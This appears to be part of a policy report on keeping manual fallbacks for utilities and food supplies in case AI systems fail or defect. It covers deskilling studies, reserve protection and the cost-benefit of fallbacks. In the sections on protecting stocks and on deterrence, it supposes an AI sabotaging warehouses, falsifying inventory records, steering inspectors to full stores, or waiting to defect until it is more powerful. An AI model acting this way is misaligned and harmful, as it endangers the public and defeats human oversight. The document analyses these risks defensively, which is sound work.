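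*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) puts the yields from the later phase into a network model of the 2022 trade in the same four crops. In the model, each country's exports shrink in proportion to its harvest, no new trade links form, and most countries lose between 25% and 50% of their food imports.

The assumption about exports seems optimistic. Suppose a country harvests 100 million tons, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls by 30%, it still exports 21 million tons in the model, but a government that fed its own people first would export nothing. The model also leaves out prices and the wider collapse of industry.

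These studies describe a world without electricity, which is far worse than a world without AI. In Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?*, Jehn said that many of the worst predictions wouldn't come true if power returned within a few months. A shorter interruption could still ruin a harvest if it kept fertilizer from arriving in time for planting, so a food reserve should include supplies for farms.

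Gruetzemacher argues that reserves like these would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher slightly overstates the case in saying that no state has acted on the research, since Advanced Science News mentions an Argentine contingency plan for nuclear winter. In *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled* (2017), Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues judged that even minimal preparation could let people survive the loss of both sunlight and industry.

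### Who would share out the supplies?

Large retailers use software to decide what goes on each truck. After a cyberattack in April 2025, the British retailer Marks & Spencer had to run parts of its food business by hand. Its shops had less on the shelves, and more food went to waste.

A government could not easily take over this work. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency had 103 employees in 2024 and a network of about 1,500 companies and communities, according to its own presentation (2025). In practice, the companies' own dispatchers would have to direct the trucks, following priorities agreed with the government beforehand.

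Dispatchers could make the job much easier by not forecasting what customers want. Under British rationing in the Second World War, each household registered with particular shops, and a shop received supplies according to its number of registered customers, which clerks could work out by hand. At half a kilogram per person, the city of 200,000 served by the water works would need 100 tons of staples a day, or four 25-ton truckloads, and the schedule for those trucks would fit on one sheet of paper.

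Medicines are harder to ration this way because patients can't swap one drug for another. Pharmacies would need printed lists of who takes what, updated before the emergency.

### Protecting stocks from an AI that knows where they are

Finland keeps quiet about its reserves for security reasons, and the Nordic Labour Journal says many Finns hardly knew they existed. Secrecy won't hide such reserves from an AI that managed the warehouse or booked the deliveries. Even an AI without that access could probably find many of the sites from satellite pictures and shipping records.

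Spreading the stocks out protects them better. If nine days of supplies sit in three warehouses and an attacker ruins two, three days are left. If they sit in 90 small stores and the attacker ruins two, 8.8 days are left. But this doesn't prevent a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in refrigeration software that all 90 stores use. Food in people's kitchens is the hardest to attack, since it is in millions of places and most of it needs no software. Large transformers are among the easiest to attack. Pereira notes that they are often isolated and unprotected, and a spare kept beside the working one is exposed to the same attack.

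An AI could also falsify the inventory without touching the goods, so that the records show nine months of grain when the silos hold four. Inspectors can catch this by counting the goods in person. If a tenth of the stores are short, inspectors who visit 30 at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that is short. They should choose the stores by drawing lots, because an AI that picked them could steer the inspectors to full ones.

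Spreading rumors may be the easiest attack. A convincing false report that food is running out could empty the shops in a day. Rationing food to registered customers would limit the damage, because nobody could buy more than their share.

### Don't stocks for war and storms already cover this?

Planners may reasonably object that existing reserves are enough, because grain feeds people whatever caused the emergency. Finland is the best case for this view. Its National Emergency Supply Agency (2026) announced a war scenario for businesses to plan with, and wants them to prepare for severe, drawn-out crises. Nobody designed Finland's reserves for an AI shutdown, but they would easily cover one. Even if the fallback produced nothing for 90 days, essential demand at 70% of normal would use only 63 days of normal supplies.

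Reserves for storms are much less useful while AI is switched off, because people stock them expecting help to arrive within days. A family with three days of food and a hospital with two days of diesel both depend on someone outside the affected area to resupply them. If a common-cause failure has disabled AI across a whole continent, there may be nobody outside the area who can do so.

Reserves meant for war or terrorism can have legal conditions that don't fit an AI emergency. Since 2006, the US electricity industry's Spare Transformer Equipment Program has required its members to sell spares to one another after a terrorist attack, if the president has declared an emergency. Sabotage by an AI might not count as terrorism, and lawyers could spend weeks arguing about it. The program could fix this now by adding a sentence covering AI sabotage to its contracts.

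A war reserve is also unlikely to contain the small things that a fallback without AI needs, such as mechanical overload relays, pump seals and printed valve maps. They cost little, and the water works could keep them in one locked room. The water works has to buy them itself, because a national agency won't know which seals its pumps take.

The objection is weakest if a war and an AI failure happen together, as Christiano thought they might. The army would then need the same diesel as the hospitals and pumping stations. If a government had counted the same five months of fuel toward both the war and the AI shutdown, it would run out sooner than planned.

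## Do people keep the skills to take over from AI?

Spare pump seals and valve maps are useful only if someone at the waterworks still knows how to fit the seals and read the maps. Operators who spend years watching an AI run the pumps may lose that knowledge without noticing, because their daily work never tests it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how operators in automated industrial plants lose the skills they need to take over. Designers automate everything they can and leave the operators the rest, which tends to be the hard part. The operators also have to take over when the automation fails, but it rarely fails, so they get little practice. When it does fail, something unusual is going on, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

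A practiced operator can move a plant to a new setting in a few steps, but an unpracticed one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from the corrections. Operators who ran plants by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over suddenly from a computer doesn't have that time.

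Watching the automation is a poor substitute for practice. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a screen where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training. At one automated plant, the night shift ran the process manually when managers weren't present, which probably helped the operators' skills.

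### Three ways to lose a skill

Experts can forget their skills, newcomers may never learn them, and experienced staff can leave. Practice helps with forgetting, but it can't replace training for people who never learned the skills, and neither practice nor training prevents experienced staff from retiring.

Bainbridge worried that later generations of operators would not have the skills to run automated plants by hand. The people supervising those plants in 1983 had once run them manually and were still "riding on their skills". Researchers now call this failure to gain skills never-skilling, to distinguish it from deskilling, the loss of skills people already had.

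### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopies?

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, done on days when the AI was off. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

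A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations. The patients were also somewhat younger. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which could happen if those clinics had been lucky in the first three months.

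Even with the AI on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before they had any AI. They may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of advanced growths found per examination didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

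Three months also seems too short for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when the AI was off. If so, the problem is a habit of relying on the AI, and it might pass fairly quickly once people know they won't have the AI again.

A later Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline. It followed one center for three years and matched more than 4,700 examinations. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved at working without AI. The research team included developers of the AI system, so it had an interest in the result. The two studies leave open whether AI makes experienced doctors worse.

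### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away one automatic system after another. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours each.

The pilots' hand-flying skills held up well and were mostly just rusty. While flying an arrival with no autopilot and no display showing them how to steer, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses, although just two of the 16 pilots ever practiced flying this way. They did miss some speeds and altitudes.

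Navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, the pilots had to use radio beacons and keep track of their own position. They had all learned to do this but no longer practiced it. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the approach.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off. A similar failure contributed to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected,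 and the crew stalled the aircraft.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they can't prove that the pilots were once better. But they describe a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, tracking their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

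So judgment and knowledge of procedure seem to fade faster than hand control. This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who wrote that physical skills deteriorate too, especially fine timing. Both can be right if hand control becomes clumsier but stays good enough for the job. At the water works, an operator who hasn't touched a valve for a year can still turn it, but may close the wrong one first or trust a gauge that is stuck.

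### Newcomers who learn with AI

Randomized trials have studied people who are still learning. In one from Anthropic's fellowship program, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers did two tasks with a code library they had never used, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged about 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and hadn't been significantly faster at the tasks.

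The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. Four people had it write all the code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the ones who chose to ask only about concepts. The quiz also came right after a task of at most 35 minutes, and more than half the participants had programmed for at least seven years. The trial therefore shows that AI can keep people from learning something new, but not that it erodes skills they already have.

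A larger experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students found a similar effect. Students who practiced mathematics with an unrestricted AI tutor got 48% higher grades in practice, but scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss. A water works could likewise have its AI ask trainees what they would do before it gives an answer.

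### Workers who lose their AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people who worked on tasks such as arithmetic and reading. Some had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed after about ten minutes. They then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it. People are unlikely to forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so the trials probably measured frustration more than lost skill. Frustrated people giving up would still be a problem early in an AI shutdown.

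A trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms comes closer to real working life. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. When the lawyers did a task without AI after three months, the seniors had benefited from using it earlier, but the juniors showed no gain on average. The juniors hadn't become worse, so this isn't evidence of deskilling, but a manager who saw only their AI-assisted drafts would have thought they were learning.

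Some workers do keep part of what they gain from AI. When a company gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-service agents, they resolved 15% more problems per hour, and they kept part of that improvement during outages. The company had trained the assistant on text from its best agents, so the others may have picked up good habits from it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants did better at data science with AI, but Shen and Tamkin note that the improvement disappeared when the consultants no longer had the AI.

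None of the workers in these studies had used AI for ten years or was responsible for keeping a city's water running. The studies suggest that people who let AI do the thinking often learn little from it, and that someone who gets good results with AI may not be able to manage without it.

### How much practice is enough?

Nobody seems to have measured how often a water or grid operator has to practice. The 1971 experiment suggests that four months is too long to go without practicing judgment and procedure. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. Simulators need to be accurate only for training fast reactions, and a very simple one can teach a plant's basic behavior.

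The skills that fade fastest are also the easiest to practice. An operator at the water works can use a paper map at a desk to work out which valves to close if a certain main bursts. But the exercises should vary. Pilots who said they practiced interpreting puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulator than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

Operators may also keep some skill by closely following what the automation does. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. But weaker navigators may find it harder to follow along, so this doesn't prove that paying attention preserves the skill.

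In aviation, this kind of research has become law. To keep flying on instruments, an American pilot must have flown six instrument approaches and performed some other procedures in the past six months. To carry passengers, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. The rules are looser where flying takes less judgment, so a pilot who flies alone in good weather can go almost two years between flights. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to handle stalls and false airspeed readings.

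The main strength of these rules is that permission lapses automatically. Managers don't have to tell a longtime colleague that they are out of practice, and airlines can't skip the practice in a busy season. But the rules preserve only the skills they cover. The 16 pilots in the simulator were all flying for airlines, yet none had kept up navigation by radio beacon.

American grid rules require much less training for field crews. Utilities must give staff who would do unusual switching jobs after a blackout at least two hours of restoration training every two years.

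The water works could copy the pilots' rule and count an operator toward its fallback only if they have run a station by hand in the past six months and dealt with at least one unannounced fault. Regular work without AI would also show whether the AI is helping junior staff learn or hiding a loss of skill, as *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) points out. Somebody has to check that the AI is off. In an early pilot of the programming trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and a warning reduced this only to about 25%. An AI-off drill is also needed to find out whether the whole organization could cope.

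### When experienced operators leave

Practice does nothing about departures. Suppose a regional utility has 200 operators who can run its equipment by hand, 8% of them leave each year, and it trains no replacements. After n years it has

200 × 0.92ⁿ

trained operators left. That is 132 after five years, 87 (about 43%) after ten and 38 after twenty. If running everything by hand takes 120 people, the utility falls short in the seventh year.

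The utility may not notice, because it fills every vacancy and still has 200 operators on its staff list, even though the new ones can't work without AI. Training about ten people a year to work without it would be enough to keep the number who can at 120. The real decline would probably be less smooth, because the people who learned before the AI arrived are mostly the oldest, and many of them will retire around the same time.

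Companies have limited reasons to prevent their staff from losing these skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm deciding how much work to leave to an AI that usually does it better than its staff. Giving people more of the work lowers output now but builds skills the firm will need if the AI fails. If workers can't easily change jobs, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn. If workers can move easily, the firm may favor its more skilled workers, because the chance to build valuable skills attracts them. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm has less need for a fallback.

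The model is purely theoretical. It assumes that the AI fails at random, and it includes only the firm's own losses. A real utility that reasoned this way would leave out most of the harm to a city without water and the possibility of its AI turning against it. This is a good reason to let a regulator set the practice requirement, as in aviation.

Some employers already make staff do part of their work without AI. Singh and colleagues mention institutions that require staff to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it, and others that require staff to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

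### Could people relearn in a crisis?

People generally relearn a skill faster than they learned it the first time, so an optimist would say that the worry is premature and that a three-month AI shutdown leaves plenty of time to relearn. Retired operators could also come back, as thousands of retired British doctors and nurses did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Suppose each skilled operator can train four others in two weeks. The utility that needs 120 people would then need only 24 who still have the skill, because they could train the other 96. If the number of skilled operators falls by 8% a year, it would take about 25 years to reach 24, compared with just over six years to drop below 120.

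But for the first two weeks only those 24 people could run the equipment, and they would have to teach at the same time. The city's tanks hold only two days of water, even at minimum service. The trainees would be practicing on real pumps, with little water to spare for their mistakes. The retired operators may remember how to operate the valves better than they remember which ones to close, especially if the network has changed since they left.

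The utility can therefore rely on relearning for the third week, but not for the first night. It needs enough people with current skills to deliver the minimum service from the first hour, and it can train the rest later if it still has teachers. People who never learned the job will have to learn it from scratch. Once the last person who knew how to run the pumps by hand has left, they will have only the manual, which an AI may have written.

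### Tasks nobody ever did by hand

Some tasks, such as those of protective relays and solar inverters, were always too fast for people, so there is no skill to preserve. Bainbridge thought failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She thought nobody should build the plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

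Others are tasks that people could do slowly but never had a reason to, such as rescheduling every pump in the city each time the price of electricity changes. The water works can drop these tasks in an emergency, so training people to do them would waste time.

For tasks that are too fast for people and too important to drop, the fallback is ordinary automation, and people need the skills to maintain it. When hackers locked the turbine controllers at the Polish heat plant, the staff kept homes warm because they could reset the controllers and reload their programs. People forget such procedures quickly, so a technician who hasn't reloaded a controller from a clean copy in the past six months should count as out of date, just like an operator who hasn't run a pump.

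## How much does a fallback cost, and how much is worth buying?

To be able to manage without AI, a utility has to buy equipment, take operators away from other work to practice every six months, and run its normal service less efficiently. It also has to accept poorer service whenever the fallback is running.

### What a utility pays for

Equipment is the easiest cost to estimate, and some of it is cheap. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a worldwide emergency radio network would cost $5 million. That would buy ten large shortwave stations and 4,000 receivers with backup power, enough to put a receiver within about 40 kilometers of 80% of the world's population. Protecting the American grid against solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would cost far more,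 roughly $20 billion according to an estimate cited in the paper.

Staff can easily cost more than equipment. The imaginary grid company needed 700 people to run its substations by hand. If an employee costs $120,000 a year and works 200 days, giving all 700 five days of practice a year costs $2.1 million.

Spain has recently given up some efficiency in normal times to keep its power grid stable. Since a blackout hit the whole country in April 2025, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, has relied more on gas and nuclear plants, even when other power is cheaper. Red Eléctrica's *‘Reinforced’ scheduling accounts for 2.34% of total electricity system costs* (2025) puts the extra cost at €422 million for the first six months. In October 2025, the extra cost was about 3 cents a day for a household using 300 kilowatt-hours a month.

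*Red Eléctrica cifra en 783 millones el coste de la operación reforzada* (Vélez, 2026) reports that the operator's total had reached €783 million by September 2026, €267 million of it from 2026. *Los españoles han pagado 2.000 millones de euros desde el apagón* (Leal, 2026) reports a total of €1.94 billion from the consultancy NERA. So even a cost that customers are already paying is hard to measure. The policy has nothing to do with AI, but a grid company that kept wider safety margins so that people could take over would also pay every day, whether or not anything went wrong.

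A fallback's poorer service does no harm until an emergency. A city living on 50 liters of water per person a day then loses business, comfort and probably some lives. No utility budgets for these losses, but they belong in the calculation because they occur even when the fallback works.

### A dormant fallback or people in charge every day

A dormant fallback sits unused between drills. The grid company could instead have its 700 people run the substations by hand every day. Their wages would be $84 million a year, 40 times the cost of the practice days, but the company would save whatever it now spends on AI to do the same work.

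Keeping people in charge means their skills don't fade, spare parts stay in stock, and nobody has to decide when to switch over. Staff who handle the equipment daily are also more likely to notice quiet sabotage. But few utilities would pay 40 times as much for these advantages, and those with competitors might go out of business if they did.

As a middle option, the water works could run one of its six pumping stations by hand at all times and switch to a different station every two months. Each station's crew would then get two months of real practice a year, and the works would give up about a sixth of what the AI scheduler saves.

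### When is a fallback worth buying?

A fallback is worth buying if the yearly chance of needing it, times the loss it prevents, is greater than its yearly cost:

p × (L₀ − L₁) > c

Here p is the chance, L₀ is the loss without the fallback, L₁ is the loss with it, and c is the yearly cost.

Suppose a fallback costs a large regional power company $20 million a year. Of this, $4 million is for equipment (a $60 million purchase spread over 15 years), $11 million for staff and practice, and $5 million for lost efficiency. If the company's AI turned against it, a long blackout would cost the region $10 billion. With the fallback the region would still lose $4 billion, because many customers would have their power rationed for weeks. The fallback therefore prevents a loss of $6 billion, and it pays if

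p > $20 million / $6 billion, or about 0.33%

Nobody can precisely estimate the chance of an AI defecting, but the company only needs to judge whether that chance is above or below one in 300 a year.

The calculation assumes that the fallback works. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that in October 2026, a year and a half after the blackout, the regulator warned that the country's procedure for restoring the grid had never been fully tested. If the fallback has a chance f of failing when the company needs it, the company should divide the threshold by (1 − f), so if the fallback fails half the time, the risk must be twice as high for it to be worth its price.

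A fallback that also helps in other emergencies is worth buying at a lower level of AI risk. Suppose a fallback costs $20 million a year, and its radios, switches and trained crews would save $200 million in a severe storm that comes once in 20 years, an average of $10 million a year. If they would also save $2 million a year in ordinary computer outages, the protection against AI needs to be worth only the remaining $8 million a year.

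| Chance that the fallback fails against AI | Threshold if AI is the only threat | Threshold if it also saves $12 million a year in storms and outages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 0.67% | 0.27% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

If there were a 1 in 200 chance each year of a wartime cyberattack in which the fallback would save $2 billion, that protection would be worth another $10 million a year, and the fallback would pay for itself even if AI never defected. But the company should count only benefits it doesn't already have. If it already owns radios and generators for storms, it already has most of the $12 million benefit in the table, so protection against AI risk has to justify nearly the whole price of anything new.

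### Trying the rule on real disasters

In *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, Golding, Kumar and Mertens of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas applied the same rule to the Texas freeze of February 2021, when more than 11 million people lost power. They multiplied the electricity that customers didn't receive by its estimated value, $6,733 per megawatt-hour for firms and $117.60 for households, and got $4.3 billion. Texas gets cold like that about once a decade, so they concluded that preventing another such outage is worth up to $430 million a year.

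The obvious measures cost less than that. By one estimate, winterizing oil and gas wells would cost $85 million to $200 million a year, and winterizing all 162 gas-fired power plants would be a one-time cost of at most $95 million.

The result depends heavily on what the economists count as a loss. The household figure is roughly what people pay for electricity, but heat is worth far more than that to a family in a freezing house. At least 111 people died. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy, so the deaths alone would add $1.1 billion. Early estimates of the whole economic loss ran from $80 billion to $130 billion. With those estimates, the limit would be $8 billion to $13 billion a year, roughly 20 to 30 times as high. Anyone who applies the rule to AI has to make the same choice about what to count, and that choice may matter as much as the chance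 of defection.

Britain is paying for a backup to satellite navigation, which ships, ambulances and mobile networks use. London Economics (2023) estimated that losing the satellites for seven days would cost the country £7.6 billion. The UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* announces £71 million to begin building eLoran, a ground-based radio system that is hard to jam. RNT Foundation's *UK Invests £180 Million in National Timing Centre to Back Up GNSS* (2026) describes a further investment in a network of clocks.

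Spread over 15 years, the two sums come to about £17 million a year. If the backup prevented half the loss from a seven-day outage, it would be worth buying if the chance of such an outage were above 0.44% a year. This estimate probably favors the backup too much, because the £71 million pays only for the start of the eLoran work. But the backup would also help in shorter outages, and jamming is already common near war zones.

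### Why companies buy too little

These calculations include everyone's losses, but a company mostly considers its own. Suppose the power company would bear 5% of the damage from the blackout, in lost sales, repairs and fines, and its customers would bear the rest. The fallback would then save the company $300 million instead of $6 billion, so it pays for the company only if the yearly chance is above 6.7%. At a chance of 1%, the fallback is worth $60 million a year to the region but only $3 million to the company, so the company will not spend $20 million a year on it.

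Texas power companies behaved much as this predicts. According to the Dallas Fed, competition lowered prices, but without a requirement to winterize, the industry paid little attention to rare cold. A similar freeze in 2011 had not led to a law requiring it. Steffenson adds that resilience is almost impossible to quantify until a company needs it, so companies put it off.

AI makes the problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. If an AI scheduler wore out a city's pumps without anyone noticing, the damage would be diffuse, delayed and hard to trace.

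### Mandates, subsidies and insurance

A government can require utilities to have a fallback, as Perez proposes, and let them add the cost to customers' bills. With two million customers, the power company would charge each of them $10 a year. A mandate also stops careful companies from losing business to careless ones. But companies may do only what an inspector can see.

Texas introduced winterizing rules after 2021. *Texas electrical grid remains vulnerable to extreme weather events* (Golding, 2023) found that the rules and other changes had fixed many shortcomings, and a cold snap around Christmas 2022 caused no rolling blackouts. But power plants and gas facilities still failed in the cold, and one cold snap is too little evidence to show how much of the improvement came from the rules.

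It also matters whom the rules cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the developers of general-purpose AI and the firms that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak safety rules can backfire if they apply only to the adapting firms, while suitable standards for both groups can improve safety as well as performance. The model doesn't include utilities or fallbacks, but it is a reason to keep developers under safety rules even when their customers have hand switches.

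Subsidies avoid a fight over who pays. If the chance is 1%, the government would have to give the power company at least $17 million a year, the difference between the cost and what the company gains. Because the company doesn't much want the fallback, the government should pay for completed drills as well as equipment, or the company may neglect the equipment. Subsidies make more sense for things that no single company can sell, such as a navigation signal that anybody can receive.

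An insurer can offer a lower premium to a utility with a good fallback, but it gains from prevention only to the extent that it would otherwise have to pay. In Texas, insured losses were between $10 billion and $20 billion, or 8% to 25% of total losses. Insurers also have no past claims to help them estimate how often AI systems will turn against their users, and a common-cause failure would bring in claims from every utility at once. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a narrow, deep and restrictive insurance mandate for advanced AI would be better than a broad, shallow and permissive one. For a power company, that might mean compulsory cover with high limits for long blackouts caused by its AI, with little other cover required.

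A mandate seems best for minimum service, since other people bear most of the harm when that service fails. Insurance could add some pressure, but a city shouldn't depend on it to keep water running.

### Would a fallback encourage people to take more risks with AI?

People sometimes offset a safety improvement by behaving less carefully. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites the best-known example, Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that mandatory seatbelts led to more aggressive driving. Peltzman thought this canceled most or all of the benefit, though later studies have generally found a smaller effect. Likewise, a manager who knows that the crew can always take over by hand may let an AI run equipment that would otherwise have been off limits to it.

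*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that when software automatically undoes an AI agent's mistakes, its developers can let the agent guess and fail more often. They get a faster product while someone else pays for the constant repairs.

The power company's figures show roughly how large this effect would have to be to outweigh the benefit of a fallback. At a 1% yearly chance of failure, the expected loss without a fallback is $100 million a year. With the fallback it is $40 million, plus the $20 million that the fallback costs. The fallback would do more harm than good if it made the company so careless that the chance rose above 2%, or if it led the company to give the AI so much more to do that a failure caused more than twice the damage. Either could happen over 20 years.

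Knowing that a backup exists might make people neglect the grid's defenses, but it might also discourage terrorists who want to destroy civilization. Denkenberger and colleagues assume in their calculations that the net effect is zero on average, which is a guess.

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, take the worry much further. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, and she would die instead of breaking an ankle.

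Their argument about AI has the same structure. It has four premises. Some serious failure will happen. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful by then. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. If all four hold, people shouldn't make AI safer.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. The first is that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is far harder to achieve than destruction. The second is that people may learn from the first failure, and the third is that they may gain a great deal from AI in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn fast enough, or that anyone can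 be confident the benefits outweigh a final catastrophe.

The remaining reply is to reduce the damage, as a net under the climber would. This reply matters most here because a fallback is much more like a net than like chalk, which improves the climber's grip. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures to reduce damage, unless those measures speed up the development of more powerful AI. But they warn that these measures can't keep up with unlimited damage and may also postpone the first failure.

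Manual switches at the waterworks don't make an AI less likely to malfunction, so they don't postpone an accidental failure. They may even help stop a dangerous AI sooner, since people with a fallback are more willing to switch off a suspicious AI while it is still weak. The argument that delaying a failure can make it worse is more troubling for deterrence, because a fallback might persuade an AI to wait and then defect ten years later with far more power. That is a reason to use the ten years to improve the fallback, or to stop making the AI more powerful.

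Readers raised the second possibility in an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues. One pointed out that some safety advocates mainly want to halt development, which would stop the climb. Another asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. That seems too harsh, because the conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain.

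Refusing to build fallbacks wouldn't stop people from relying on AI. Utilities are adopting it because it saves money, mostly without asking what they would do if it turned on them. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that what counts is whether people can still, in practice, reverse the decision to hand work to AI, and a tested fallback helps them do so.

A utility can still guard against its own overconfidence. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* recommends that each automatic recovery count against the record of the agent that made it necessary, and points to aviation, where safety programs record near misses. The water works could treat every unplanned switch to manual control as an incident, even if no customer lost water. It could also give the AI a new task only after the crew has shown that they can deliver minimum service without AI doing that task.

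### Would the money do more good in alignment research?

Alignment research could make defection less likely everywhere, while a fallback protects one place. At a 1% chance of defection, the power company's fallback prevents an expected loss of $60 million a year. If 100 similar companies faced the same risk, spending $20 million a year on alignment would do as much good by lowering the chance from 1% to 0.994% at each. That improvement is so small that alignment research could easily be the better buy for society. But nobody can measure whether a given $20 million would achieve it. The other companies' regions would also get 99% of the benefit, and the company's own customers have a stronger claim on the money they pay for electricity.

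Denkenberger and colleagues compared spending on AI safety with spending on a different kind of fallback, a plan for feeding people and keeping in touch with them if industry stopped worldwide. One version of their model used a poll at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and the other used Sandberg's estimates. In both versions, they were about 99% confident that the first money spent on such plans would do more for humanity's long-term future than extra money for AI safety. For the 30-millionth dollar, their confidence was 88% in one version and about 50% in the other.

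The plans do so well largely because the model assumes that people had spent under $100,000 directly on them, compared with $3 billion on AI safety, and that each further dollar does less good than the one before. The other inputs are mostly opinions, several of the authors worked on such plans themselves, and AI has changed a great deal since 2021. The result is a decent argument for cheap, neglected measures such as the $5 million radio network, but it doesn't show that a $20 billion grid upgrade is a better use of money than alignment research. In an earlier version, Denkenberger and colleagues wrote that AI safety was more important and deserved more money in total, but that both causes deserved more than they were getting.

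The objection also assumes that money for fallbacks has to come out of the alignment budget, but spending on both could increase. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones found that in most scenarios the United States would be justified in spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk that AI wipes out humanity, even if future generations count for nothing. That is nearly $300 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of both alignment work and fallbacks. The figure depends on how much risk the spending would remove, which nobody knows. Jones also found that spending nothing can be right if the risk is low and the available measures don't work.

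Success in alignment research would change how much fallback is worth buying. If it brought the chance of defection well below one in 300 a year, the power company could drop its fallback, unless it wanted to keep one for storms and war. But the company would first need a way to know that the chance had fallen that far.

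## How can anyone tell whether a fallback would work and be used?

For its calculation, the power company needed to know how often its fallback would fail when needed. It can't learn that from a written plan. Someone has to switch the AI off and see how the fallback performs. Even a fallback that passes this test won't help if the people in charge never order its use.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

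Companies often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if people staff the manual process, can still do the work without AI, and practice often enough to keep that ability. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" if the company has let the manual process decline, regardless of what is written in its plan.

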